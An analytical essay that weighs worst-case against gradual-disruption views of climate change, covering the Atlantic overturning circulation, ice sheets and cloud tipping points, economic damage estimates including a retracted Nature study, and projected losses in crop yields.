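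Two papers from 2026 conflict more directly. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) slowly warmed a simulated planet by 10 °C. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened by about 1.6 sverdrups (Sv) per degree and fell to 6 Sv at 7 °C of warming, but it recovered promptly whenever they cooled the planet. Doubling or tripling the rate of emissions made almost no difference.

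In the model used in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), the speed of warming determined whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapsed. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation survived 5.5 °C of warming. When it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, about today's rate, the collapse began at 2 °C. Fast warming makes the surface water lighter before the deep water, whereas slow warming gives the deep ocean time to become lighter too, so surface water can still sink.

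However, the result depends on a correction to the model. Climate models probably make the circulation too stable, so van Westen and colleagues added a constant 0.45 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic, close to the amount that tips their model without any warming. When they added 0.18 Sv instead, the circulation recovered under a middle emissions scenario that had made it collapse with 0.45 Sv. Nobody knows which correction best represents the real ocean.

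Greenland's meltwater, which most models leave out, might supply part of the extra push needed for the AMOC to collapse. It comes to only about 0.01 Sv today. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* raised it to 0.09 Sv by 2100 and more than 0.3 Sv by 2300, and found little effect on how abrupt or reversible changes in the AMOC were. A preprint by Holden and colleagues is much more pessimistic, according to Thorsson (2026) in *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*. It estimates a 10 to 23% chance that a collapse is already unavoidable, depending on how fast Greenland is melting.

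On this evidence, an AMOC shutdown before 2100 looks unlikely and a large weakening looks likely, but the risk of a shutdown grows quickly after 2100. In *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm*, Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) found that, in one model with very high emissions, a collapse was exceptionally unlikely by 2100, 20% likely by 2150 and 95% likely by 2200. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for current policies, but the 1 to 5% that Halstead took from models in 2022, for 4 °C of warming, now looks too low. Halstead thought at the time that the models probably understated the risk.

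### What a shutdown would do

Rahmstorf's institute, PIK, estimates that once the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) had tipped, it would take another 50 to 100 years to wind down. Northern Europe would then lose much of its heating. With intermediate emissions, one London winter in ten would bring cold approaching −20 °C, and extremes in Oslo could reach −48 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *Ocean current collapse could trigger profound cooling in northern Europe*. Greater global warming would offset more of this cooling. *How much AMOC weakening would cool Europe in a warming climate?*, by Alastrué de Asenjo and Schaumann, used 72 simulations and found that sizeable parts of Europe could end up colder than before industrialisation if emissions were low, but that most regions would not cool on balance if emissions were high.

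Cold winters alone would not cause a rich country to collapse. People in Winnipeg already live with −20 °C. Britain would have to rebuild its houses, pipes and power stations to cope with such cold, at great expense.

The effect on rain is more worrying. The tropical rain belt tends to lie towards the warmer hemisphere, so a colder North Atlantic would shift it south. The IPCC expects that a collapse could weaken the African and Asian monsoons and dry out Europe. Keating reports that more than half the world's people live in regions whose monsoons could change. In one modelling study that Keating cites, the Amazon's wet and dry seasons swapped places, although the study left out global warming.

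In one scenario in Global Tipping Points' *Communities, economies and displacement* (2023), the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) shuts down, and the areas suitable for growing wheat and maize each shrink by nearly half. Crop farming largely disappears from the British Isles. Harvests might shrink less than the suitable land, since farmers would have decades to change crops or irrigate. Still, of all the tipping points, an AMOC shutdown has the clearest route to a global catastrophe, because it could damage several major farming regions in the same few decades. Iceland's government declared a possible shutdown a national security threat in November 2025.

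### Ice sheets and the sea

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and in places that ground slopes down towards the interior. When warm seawater melts the edge, the ice retreats into deeper water, where the front is thicker and flows faster into the sea. This can continue without further warming. A collapse would raise sea level by about 3 to 5 metres, depending on how much ice was lost.

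Halstead's figure of around 5 metres over 100 years is at the fast end. In a 2022 assessment of tipping points in *Science*, Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the collapse would probably take about 2,000 years, and at least 500. At those speeds it would add between about 15 cm and a metre per century. The IPCC could not rule out a rise of 5 metres from all causes by 2150, but only under very high emissions and with low confidence.

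Greenland's ice loss is slower and even harder to reverse. An OECD table puts the threshold at 1.5 °C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3 °C, and describes the loss as irreversible for millennia. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Guo and colleagues found this feedback in the same simulations in which the ocean recovered. Greenland had lost a fifth of its ice by the time warming reached 6 °C, enough to raise the sea by 1.5 metres. The ice sheet kept shrinking after warming stopped, and cooling only slowed the loss.

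If sea level rose by a metre in a century, countries would lose a great deal of coastal land and many people would have to move, but few buildings last a hundred years anyway. This fits the gradual-disruption view. A rise of five metres in a century would be about ten times today's rate, and Shanghai, Kolkata and Dhaka would have to retreat or build defences faster than any large city ever has.

### Losing the low clouds

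Sheets of low cloud called stratocumulus cover large areas of the subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight to space. They survive because their tops lose heat to the air above. The cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, which brings up moisture from the sea. More greenhouse gas overhead slows this heat loss. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a patch of this cloud in fine detail and found that it broke up abruptly at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They estimated that this would warm the planet by a further 8 °C, and that the clouds would return only once carbon dioxide had fallen far below 1,200 parts per million.

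Halstead estimates that the 8 °C of warming would arrive within years to decades, on top of about 5 °C already reached by then, and that hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die. This would be faster and more severe than anything else described in this section.

Carbon dioxide would not reach the threshold by 2100 even under High, the top scenario of the new set. Raising the concentration from about 430 to 1,200 parts per million would mean adding some 6,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air, while emissions under High total 3,820 billion tonnes by 2100. Even if land and sea absorbed none of that, the concentration would stay below 950. Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2022 that carbon dioxide could approach the threshold by the end of this century, which was true of the scenario now retired.

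People could reach the threshold over several centuries, but only by burning most of the fossil fuel in the highest estimates of what they could ever extract. The threshold is uncertain because it comes from a simulation of a small patch of sky.

### The "Hothouse Earth" argument

In *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene* (2018), Will Steffen and colleagues suggested that warming might continue after humans stopped causing it. Steffen and several of the co-authors later helped to write *Climate Endgame*, which repeats the idea as a very worst case. The argument has four steps:

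1. Warming weakens the forests, frozen soils and oceans that store carbon, and melts ice that reflects sunlight. Both effects cause more warming.
2. Some of these changes have tipping points that the world could cross at around 2 °C.
3. Crossing one makes it more likely that the world will cross others.
4. Beyond some threshold, perhaps as low as 2 °C, the changes together would carry the planet to 4 or 5 °C without further help from people, and raise the sea by 10 to 60 metres over the long run.

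This is not a runaway greenhouse, because the temperature would settle at the higher level.

Few climate scientists dispute that such feedbacks exist, and evidence for nearby thresholds has grown. A 2025 assessment, covered in Global Government Forum's *First climate ‘tipping point’ has been crossed, finds major report*, concluded that warm-water coral reefs have already passed their tipping point. The links between tipping points are less certain. Nico Wunderling, who studies them, told Keating that the Atlantic circulation has the strongest interactions with the others, because it affects ice, winds and rainfall. But some links work against a cascade. *How much do we actually know about AMOC collapse*, a forum post that draws on a review by Wunderling and colleagues, notes that a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation could help preserve Greenland's ice by cooling the region.

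The jump from 2 °C of warming to 4 or 5 °C has the least support. By Steffen and colleagues' own estimate, carbon feedbacks would add about 0.5 °C by 2100 to a world at 2 °C, roughly half of it because land and sea would absorb less carbon. If each further degree of warming also added a quarter of a degree, the warming would level off at about 2.7 °C. In Guo and colleagues' model, the temperature held roughly steady after emissions stopped at any level of warming up to 6 °C, and kept rising only when they stopped at 7 °C or more.

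Halstead also cites the distant past, when the planet was more than 17 °C hotter several times without runaway warming killing all life. Roughly three million years ago, it was about 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and it later cooled into the ice ages.

Those who take Hothouse Earth seriously can reply that the models are incomplete. Kemp and colleagues list feedbacks that models often omit, including thawing permafrost, carbon lost to drought and fire in the Amazon, and weakening natural absorption of carbon. This is a fair criticism of the models, but it doesn't apply to the geological record, which reflects every feedback, including those nobody has thought of. However, people are releasing carbon faster than at any known time in geological history, so slower episodes may be a poor guide. Past warm periods are strong evidence against a runaway, but they do not rule out a climate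 that settles at 4 or 5 °C, since the Earth has had such climates for millions of years at a time. The threshold at 2 °C is a conjecture. An extra half degree or so from feedbacks is much more plausible, and it would make every other danger in this debate worse.

### Why a true runaway is out of reach

A planet cools by radiating heat to space, and a hotter surface normally radiates more. But a very moist atmosphere blocks so much of this heat that the outflow stops rising at about 280 watts per square metre, however hot the surface becomes. The oceans would boil away only if the Earth absorbed more sunlight than that for long enough, and it now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. The Sun is slowly brightening, but it will take a billion years or more to raise the absorbed sunlight to that limit.

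Greenhouse gases could bring runaway warming closer by melting ice and changing clouds, but Halstead reports that in models a runaway requires at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Reaching that level would mean adding about 5.5 trillion tonnes of carbon to the air. Estimates of the carbon in recoverable fossil fuels range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, and land and sea would absorb a good part of what was emitted. Older estimates of 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes made a runaway seem more plausible, but they included coal that nobody could mine.

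### What tipping points add to the worst-case view

The view that climate change will cause only gradual disruption assumes that people will have time to adapt and will know roughly what to adapt to. A shutdown of the Atlantic circulation would weaken both assumptions. Within one long lifetime, a country that had spent decades preparing its farms and houses for heat might have to prepare them for cold and drought instead.

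Tipping points also make some damage permanent. Most warming stops soon after emissions do, but a society that regained its wealth after a disaster could not restore Greenland's ice, even if it could rebuild its cities. Halstead puts the risk of extinction from the direct effects of climate change at no more than about 1 in 100,000, but still thinks that an extremely hot planet would make it much harder to recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic.

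Most of the harm would come after 2100, although people's actions may determine much of it long before then. In one of the models that Drijfhout and colleagues examined, the circulation shuts down along nearly the same path under low emissions as under very high ones. They think it may already have tipped by 2050, before the two scenarios diverge much. The shutdown itself comes in the following century, so a study that stops at 2100 would not include it.

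## The argument that humanity survives and keeps getting richer

The most careful defence of the gradual-disruption view is set out most fully in Halstead's book-length report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*. It concludes that climate change will not kill everyone, and that the average person in 2100 will probably be richer than the average person today. The argument starts from the point that a hotter planet with weaker ocean currents and higher seas could be a much worse place to live but still habitable. Halstead, who helped to set up a fund for climate charities and calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world, is not arguing for doing nothing.

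### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emissions will stay far below the old worst case, so warming of more than about 4 °C this century is unlikely.
2. No direct effect of warming, such as heat, flooding or crop loss, can reach everyone.
3. Humans and their ancestors lived through large climate changes with far less technology than people have now.
4. Economic growth adds more to average income than climate damage takes away.
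5. Wealth and technology allow people to adapt to much of the remaining harm.
6. Therefore humanity survives, and average living standards keep rising.

The argument concludes that humanity will survive and that living standards will keep rising. Premises 2 and 3 concern the first claim, which rules out extinction but not collapse. The second depends on growth and adaptation. Neither claim covers war or state failure, which Halstead estimates separately.

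The second premise is strong when applied to extinction. Halstead argues that people at high latitudes and altitudes would survive even 10 °C of warming, and that it would take more than 20 °C to make the main farming regions lethal to crops. Burning all recoverable fossil fuels would most likely cause about 7 °C of warming, which is far below that level, though Halstead admits there is little research on farming above 4.4 °C.

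### The emissions premises four years on

Later work has supported Halstead's most important estimate, which put the chance of emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. In 2026, the scenario designers dropped that pathway as implausible. The estimate of warming under existing policies, about 2.7 °C with a 5% chance of 4 °C, has also held up fairly well. Hausfather's newer runs give 2.9 °C by 2100, with about a 3% chance of 4 °C.

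Halstead was also right about coal. The 2022 report treats much of the world's coal as out of reach because extracting it would require burning deep seams underground and collecting the gas, which nobody has managed commercially in a century of trying. Without that technology, people could emit about 1,200 billion tonnes more carbon, or 4,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions in the new High scenario total 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, which is close to that limit.

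Halstead's political forecast looks less accurate. Halstead expected climate policy to strengthen and bring the most likely warming down to between 2 and 2.5 °C. The report mentioned the Inflation Reduction Act, which the US Senate passed while the report was being finished. In 2025 Congress repealed much of the law's support for clean energy.

A rule of thumb in Halstead's report has also weakened. He reasons that very high emissions require very fast economic growth, so the people who face the most warming will also be the best able to cope. That was true of SSP5-8.5, in which the average person earns about $140,000 a year by 2100. But the High scenario describes a poor and divided world, so the hottest plausible future may have little growth to pay for sea walls.

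### What happened in hotter worlds

The Earth has been much hotter than anything people are likely to cause, and most of the time life did well. Science News' *How hot can Earth get?* points out that *Homo sapiens* evolved in, and still lives in, one of the planet's rare ice ages (periods with ice at the poles). The table gives Halstead's figures for five hot periods. The temperatures are central estimates with wide margins of error.

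| Period | Years ago | Warmer than before industry by | Effect on life |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Permian and early Triassic | 250 million | 17 °C | About 90% of marine species died out |
| Mid-Cretaceous | 90 million | 20 °C | No clear rise in extinctions |
| Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) | 56 million | 17 °C | Many single-celled seafloor species died out, and many mammals became smaller |
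| Miocene Climatic Optimum | 16 million | 7 °C | No major extinction |
| Mid-Pliocene | 3 million | 3 °C | No known plant extinctions, though many species moved |

The extinction in the first row is a problem for this argument. Huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia released 30 to 40 trillion tonnes of carbon, at least ten times the amount in recoverable fossil fuels. Seawater off southern China reached about 40 °C. It was the worst extinction on record and the only known mass extinction of insects. Scientific American's *What Ancient Mass Extinctions Tell Us about the Future* presents it as a warning, under the line "Carbon dioxide has done plenty of damage before".

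Halstead accepts that warming and extinction went together until about 180 million years ago, but argues that they have not since. He takes his explanation from the geologist Paul Wignall. In the earlier period, nearly all land formed one supercontinent, Pangaea. Its interior was too far from the sea to get much rain, so the slow chemical reaction between rain and rock removed less carbon dioxide from the air. Its short coastline left less shallow sea where limestone could form and lock carbon away. After Pangaea broke up, eruptions on a similar scale barely show in the fossil record. The earlier eruptions in Siberia also burned through salt deposits and released gases that destroy the ozone layer, in quantities that cars and power stations do not emit. These gases may have caused most of the deaths on land.

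This is plausible, but it came after the fact, to explain why one set of disasters stopped. In a passage Halstead quotes, Wignall concedes that the deaths on land remain a puzzle, since later eruptions should have released the same gases but did not have the same result. The record does support the modest claim that warming alone, even of 10 °C or more, need not wipe out most life on land.

### Whether the speed of change spoils the comparison

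During the PETM the planet warmed by about 5 °C over 3,000 to 20,000 years. Human-caused warming is now 0.27 °C a decade, or 16 to 110 times as fast. Speed matters because plants and animals survive warming mainly by moving towards the poles or uphill, and a species dies out if its habitat moves faster than it can. An oak wood can survive a shift over thousands of years that would kill it if it happened within a hundred.

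Halstead treats this as the best objection to the evidence from the distant past and answers it by pointing to the end of the last ice age. The planet as a whole warmed slowly then, but some regions warmed quickly. Ice cores suggest that Greenland warmed by more than 10 °C within 20 to 60 years, and the south-western United States may have warmed by 4 °C in less than a century. Few plant species died out. They moved to new areas, and different mixtures of species grew in the old ones.

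Many of the largest mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, did disappear around that time. If the climate killed them, the example counts against the argument it is meant to support. Halstead is more than 90% confident that hunters were the main cause. His reasons are that the extinctions followed the arrival of humans on one continent after another, and that most of these animals had already survived a dozen or more similar swings in climate. Specialists remain about evenly divided on the cause.

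The reply only partly answers the objection. When one region warms quickly and its neighbours do not, its plants and people have somewhere to go. The earlier warming also began from ice-age cold, so it brought most places closer to the conditions that living things prefer. Today's warming starts from an already warm period and affects every continent at once, and farms and motorways lie across many of the routes along which forests would spread.

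The human part of the record is even weaker evidence. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has lived through global temperatures from about 5 °C below the pre-industrial level to about 1 °C above it. Warming is now around 1.4 °C, which is already at or beyond the edge of that range. The ancestors who lived when the planet was 3 °C warmer were small-brained apes that walked upright in Africa. Their survival offers some reassurance about human biology, but they did not depend on farming as people do now. The record is also biased by selection, because only a species whose ancestors all survived can look back at it, and several other kinds of human died out.

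Farming is the largest difference between the last ice age and now. In 2001 the anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that agriculture was impossible then because the climate was cold and changed too erratically from decade to decade, and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. People took up farming only after the climate settled, within roughly the past 12,000 years, and every city and state since has depended on farming.

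Halstead accepts that this breaks the analogy with early humans and instead cites evidence that cereal yields have about tripled in sixty years while the world warmed. The theory also gives only limited support to the worst-case view, because cold and a shortage of carbon dioxide won't be problems for future farmers. Erratic weather might be, but we can't tell from the ice age how much of it modern farming could withstand.

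### How economists put a price on warming

Most of the dispute about living standards concerns the *damage function*, a formula that converts a temperature into a loss of income. An economist first projects what the world would earn if the climate stayed as it was, and then takes away a share that grows with the temperature:

income with warming = income without warming × (1 − D)

A common formula for climate damage is D = a × T², where D is the share of world output lost and T is the warming in degrees Celsius. If 4 °C of warming costs 5% of world output, a is 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003. The same formula gives a loss of a little over 1% at 2 °C and 11% at 6 °C, and warming would have to reach almost 13 °C to halve the world's income. Nobody has evidence for that last figure, which comes from extending a smooth curve fitted to mild warming to temperatures that would make much of the tropics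 deadly.

Halstead used to distrust these models for that reason but now trusts them more, arguing that warming above 4.4 °C has become unlikely and that researchers have studied the effects below that level in detail. This argument is reasonable for this century but less reassuring for the next, when 4 °C becomes much more likely if policies stay as they are.

### Adding up the sectors

Some researchers estimate the loss from the bottom up. They work out how a given amount of warming would affect harvests, coastal property, workers' output, electricity demand and so on, then feed the results into a model of the whole economy in which prices and trade adjust. Halstead compares six such studies, which put the cost of 4 °C of warming at between 2% and 6% of world output in 2100. The one Halstead trusts most, by Takakura and colleagues (2019), covers nine kinds of damage, including river floods,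 undernourishment and deaths from heat, and gives a loss of about 6%.

These totals are probably too low, because a study built this way counts only the damage that its researchers thought to include. None of the six covers tipping points or conflict, and only two put a value on lost lives, as opposed to lost work. When Simon Dietz and colleagues added several tipping points in 2021, the estimated harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide rose by about 25%. But their model also treated a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation as a net benefit to the world, which Halstead rightly finds hard to believe.

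Halstead isn't very worried about the omission because he considers a shutdown improbable. Multiplying a 5% chance of 4 °C by a 5% chance of a shutdown at that temperature gives 1 in 400, which would add little to the average cost. But the 5% chance of a shutdown now looks too low.

An industry's share of output is also a poor measure of how much people need what it produces. If half the world's harvest were lost, food prices would soar, and hungry people would spend everything they had or riot. Yet because farming, forestry and fishing make up only about 4% of the world economy, a crude calculation would put the loss at 2% of income, roughly the cost of a mild recession. The better models allow for rising prices, but they still describe an economy that keeps functioning while it adjusts.

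### Inferring the damage from past weather

The other approach works from the top down, estimating damage from data on economic output, including kinds of damage that nobody thought to list. Researchers compare each country's output in hotter and cooler years. This avoids most of the problem with comparing countries such as Norway and Nigeria, whose outputs also differ because of their history and institutions.

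Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published the best-known top-down study in 2015. It implies that 4 °C of warming would cut world output by about 23%, with a 5% chance of a loss as large as 60%. Halstead prefers the sector studies, because the top-down results change a great deal with the choice of statistical model and because they use the effects of short-term weather to estimate those of lasting climate change. This can overstate the damage, since a farmer who loses a crop to one unexpectedly hot summer would plant something else if hot summers became normal. It can also understate the damage, since a region can get through one dry year on stored water but not through twenty, and no record of past weather includes a metre of sea-level rise.

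The highest-profile recent estimate came from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in *Nature*. The paper used about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions within countries and allowed the effects of heat and rain to build up over several years. It found that average income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial regulators, based its scenarios on this result, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

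In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Hsiang found that the result depended heavily on faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan. Removing it cut the projected loss in 2100 from about 62% to about 23%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Retracts Influential Climate‑Economy Study Over Major Data, Method Flaws*. Christof Schötz argued that the study had understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions' economies tend to rise and fall together, so data from 1,600 regions provide much less independent evidence than data from 1,600 unrelated regions would.

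The three scientists who wrote the paper told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". They corrected the data and changed the method, but *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction. They therefore retracted the paper in December 2025 and said they would submit a new version (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). Their revised estimate of the mid-century loss is 17%, only slightly lower than before, but the range around it has widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They stand by their broader findings that climate change does substantial economic damage and that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious action (PIK, 2025).

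The true loss may still be large despite the retraction. With Uzbekistan removed, the critics' estimate for 2100 is close to that of Burke and colleagues, which is still several times what the sector studies find. But including one country with a small economy had changed the estimate for the whole world by almost 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to be cautious about any one of these numbers.

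Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig reached an even higher figure in a 2024 working paper by relating world output since 1960 to swings in global temperature, instead of each country's own temperature. They argue that comparing countries misses most of the harm, because heatwaves, droughts and storms follow global temperature, especially ocean warmth, more closely than local temperature. They estimated that a rise of 1 °C lowers world output by 12% within about six years, roughly six times what earlier work had found, and that warming of 3 °C by 2100 would leave output more than 50% below what it would otherwise have been. A later version of the paper put the long-run loss from a 1 °C rise above 20%.

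Because this method treats the whole planet as one unit, it has only about sixty yearly observations, while a study of countries has thousands. Anything else that affected the whole world in the same years, such as an oil shock, can be mistaken for an effect of temperature. Bilal and Känzig adjust for oil prices and recessions, but sixty data points limit how much they can adjust for. The global temperature swings they use also last a few years at most and come largely from El Niño, which brings its own pattern of floods and droughts. A lasting degree of warming might do more or less harm than a brief one.

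### How large a loss makes people poorer than today

All of these losses are relative to a world without climate change, and headlines often leave that out. "Incomes 19% lower" sounds like a fall from where people are now. Suppose that income per person would grow by 1.5% a year without any climate damage. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 it would then triple:

1.015⁷⁴ ≈ 3.0

Climate damage would have to take away two thirds of that income to leave people poorer than they are today. But if income grows at 0.5% a year, it rises only by a factor of about 1.4, so a loss of 31% would be enough. The next table applies several of the estimates to three growth rates and shows average income in 2100 as a multiple of today's.

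| Loss from climate damage | Growth of 1.5% | Growth of 1% | Growth of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5% (sector studies, 4 °C) | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 23% (Burke and colleagues, 4 °C) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% (Bilal and Känzig, 3 °C) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 62% (Kotz and colleagues, retracted) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The premise that growth outpaces damage holds in the first column, even against the retracted figure, but fails in the last column against two of the four estimates. The premise holds if income per person rises by between 200% and 2,000% by 2100, as experts expected in a survey Halstead cites. However, Halstead also thinks that a low-growth or a very unequal future fits past trends best, and says that in the low-growth future the average person in 2100 would be not much richer than today. The High scenario describes such a low-growth world.

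### Level or growth

The table treats growth and damage as separate, but economists disagree most deeply about whether they are. Suppose a hot year costs a country 1% of its output. Economists call the loss a *level effect* if the country returns to its old growth path once the heat passes, and a *growth effect* if it resumes growing from the lower point and never catches up.

The difference between a level effect and a growth effect is small for one hot year but large for permanent warming. If every year from now to 2100 is hot, a level effect leaves income in 2100 1% below its old path. A growth effect takes off another 1% each year, leaving income 52% below that path after 74 years. This is equivalent to cutting the growth rate from 1.5% to about 0.5%, so incomes grow to about 1.4 times today's level instead of tripling. Much of the gap between estimates of a 5% loss and a 50% loss comes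 from which effect they assume.

Climate change may slow economic growth. A government that spends its budget rebuilding bridges has less left for schools, and children who miss school after a flood earn less as adults. But long-run growth comes largely from new ideas, and a vaccine or a better battery invented in Boston also works in Lagos. A hot country might fall behind for a while, but it is unlikely to keep falling further behind forever.

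The data do not settle whether warming slows economic growth or only lowers the level of output. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton (2021) compared 800 ways of relating temperature to output and found that many predicted past output about equally well, including some with no temperature effect at all. Among the best performers, models with growth effects were consistent with anything from an 84% loss to a 359% gain by 2100, while those with level effects clustered around a loss of 1 to 3%. When they let the effects of a hot year play out over several years, the results looked more like level effects. This favours Halstead's premise, though Bilal and Känzig find a loss that is not a growth effect but fades so slowly that it does much of the same damage.

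Someone who holds the worst-case view can object that nearly all these studies take their growth rate from a scenario in which civilisation survives, then subtract climate damage. The statistical studies rely on data from decades in which the world economy never collapsed, so they cannot identify the temperature at which it would, if one exists. An estimated loss of 5% or even 50% therefore describes damage to a working economy and is not evidence that the economy will keep working.

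### The people inside the average

Average income can keep rising almost regardless of what happens to the poorest people. If a billion people who each earn $1,500 a year lost half their income, it would be an unprecedented humanitarian disaster, but it would reduce the output of a world economy of about $110 trillion by less than 1%.

Halstead's report lists 29 countries where people still live close to subsistence after seventy years of little growth. Each has a population in the millions, most are in Africa, and many are already hot and depend on farming. The UN expects Africa to have 36% of the world's people by 2100. Halstead concludes that a significant fraction of people in poorer countries may end up worse off than they are now, and rejects the common argument that future victims of climate change will be rich enough to look after themselves.

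The effects on growth also seem to be largest in poor countries. Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found in 2012 that a year 1 °C hotter than usual had lowered growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points, with no clear effect in rich ones. If lasting warming had the same effect, which is far from certain, another degree would cut income growth in a poor country from, say, 1.5% a year to about 0.2%.

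Adaptation costs money, so it tends to fail where growth fails. Experiments and workplace studies suggest that people get about 9% less done at 30 °C than at 23 °C, and that air conditioning removes much of that loss. In the unequal future that Halstead considers among the most likely, most people in North America, Europe and East Asia could cool their workplaces by the end of the century, while most people in South Asia and Africa could not.

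## Whether the world could still feed itself

An economy can recover from losing a tenth of its output, but people can survive only a few weeks without food. If harvests failed, many people could go hungry even in a world that was rich on average.

Those who expect gradual disruption usually imagine a slow loss, in which harvests in 2100 are smaller than they would have been in a cooler world, but farmers and plant breeders have decades to respond. Those who fear collapse more often imagine a sudden shock, in which heat or drought ruins the harvest in several major grain regions in the same year. New wheat varieties can make up for a slow loss, but they can't help a country whose grain imports fail to arrive next month.

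### How much yield each degree costs

In June 2025, *Nature* published the most detailed study of the slow loss, by Andrew Hultgren and colleagues. They collected harvest records from 12,658 regions within countries for cassava, maize, rice, sorghum, soya beans and wheat, which together supply about two thirds of humanity's crop calories.

Hultgren and colleagues inferred how farmers will adapt from what farmers already do, whereas most earlier research assumed either that they would change nothing or that they would adapt without limit (Viglione, 2025, *Staple crops yields face ‘substantial losses’ in warming world*). If two regions normally have similar weather and yields, but the same hot summer cuts yields by 5% in one and 10% in the other, farmers in the first must be doing something protective, such as irrigating or planting hardier varieties. The researchers don't need to know what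 it is. As a region in the model grows hotter or richer, its crops respond to heat as crops do in places that are already that hot or that rich.

According to this method, each 1 °C of warming lowers the world's food output by about 120 kilocalories per person per day. The table shows yield losses relative to a world with no further warming.

| Emissions scenario | Loss in 2050 | Loss at end of century |
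|---|---|---|
| Middle (RCP4.5), without adaptation | 8.3% | 12.7% |
| Middle (RCP4.5), with adaptation and rising incomes | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Very high (RCP8.5), with adaptation and rising incomes | about 8% | about 24% |

Many headlines used the 24% loss, which comes from the retired RCP8.5 scenario. The 11% loss comes from RCP4.5, which is closer to the world's present course. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* attributes the 11% to a world in which emissions "rapidly plummet to net zero", but RCP4.5 is much less ambitious. Part of the loss has already happened, because it is measured against a world in which warming stopped in the early 2000s.

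The losses are largest at the two ends of the income scale. Under very high emissions, yields fall by 41% in the richest regions and 28% in the poorest, where many people live on cassava. Farmers in places like Iowa grow varieties bred for the highest possible yield in a mild climate, and tougher varieties would yield less in good years. In the middle scenario, adaptation reduces Africa's loss from 16% to 11.6%, but North America's only from 21.0% to 20.8%. Losses in the rich breadbaskets matter to everyone who buys imported grain, because those regions grow so much of it.

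Jyoti Singh, a crop modeller at Columbia University, praised the data but told Viglione that a model built on past harvests cannot cover the full range of possible futures. Past records don't include heat-tolerant maize that has yet to be bred or summers hotter than any so far. Earlier work was more hopeful about adaptation. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change*, which pools simulations of four major crops, gives a median loss of 6.2% without adaptation and 1.6% with it. But most of those simulations assumed that farmers would adopt the measures, while Hultgren and colleagues measured how much farmers actually do.

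### The loss in calories

The figure of 120 kilocalories probably understates what the loss would mean for today's population. Hultgren and colleagues put the total at 554 trillion kilocalories a year for each degree. Divided among 8.3 billion people, that is:

554 trillion ÷ (8.3 billion × 365) ≈ 183 kilocalories per person per day

The published figure fits a population of about 12.6 billion. That is roughly the 2100 population in the study's social and economic scenario, which assumes a divided world with high birth rates.

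A further 1.5 °C would take the world to about 2.9 °C, the central estimate for 2100 under current policies. At 183 kilocalories per degree, the loss would be about 275 kilocalories per person per day. That is equivalent to about 9% of today's food supply of roughly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, which includes food that people throw away.

People would not have to eat 9% less, however, because they don't directly eat most crop calories. Farmers feed 40% of crop calories to livestock and get only 5% back as meat, milk and eggs, according to Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today’s cropland. Why aren’t we?* Another 15% becomes biofuel and other non-food products. That leaves half available as food. The whole loss from a further 1.5 °C would be less than a seventh of the other half, which comes to at least 2,000 kilocalories per person per day.

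This is a very large reserve, but nobody has a plan for releasing it. When grain becomes scarce, its price rises, and some livestock farmers and ethanol plants buy less. But a family in Malawi living on two dollars a day stops buying maize well before a feedlot in Texas does. Laws that require a fixed share of biofuel in petrol also keep crops going to fuel instead of food when harvests are poor.

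### Whether yields will keep rising

The best reply to these figures is that yields have been rising much faster than warming lowers them. The world's croplands produced about 24% more calories in 2020 than in 2010, according to Project Drawdown's *Only half of calories produced on croplands are available for human consumption*. At that pace, about five years of growth would offset the 11% loss that Hultgren and colleagues expect by the end of the century, and about thirteen would offset the 24% loss. But some of the growth came from farming more land, and the calories available to people rose by only 17% because a larger share went to animal feed and fuel.

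Crop yields may not keep growing as fast as they have. World cereal yields have risen from about 1.4 to 4.2 tonnes per hectare since 1961, at a fairly steady rate of just under 50 kilograms per hectare a year. As yields have grown, that yearly increase has fallen from over 3% of the total to about 1%. In 2012 Deepak Ray and colleagues found that yields had stagnated, collapsed or never improved on a quarter to two fifths of the land growing the four main crops. Farmers in the United States and China already get yields close to the maximum that their climate and current crop varieties allow.

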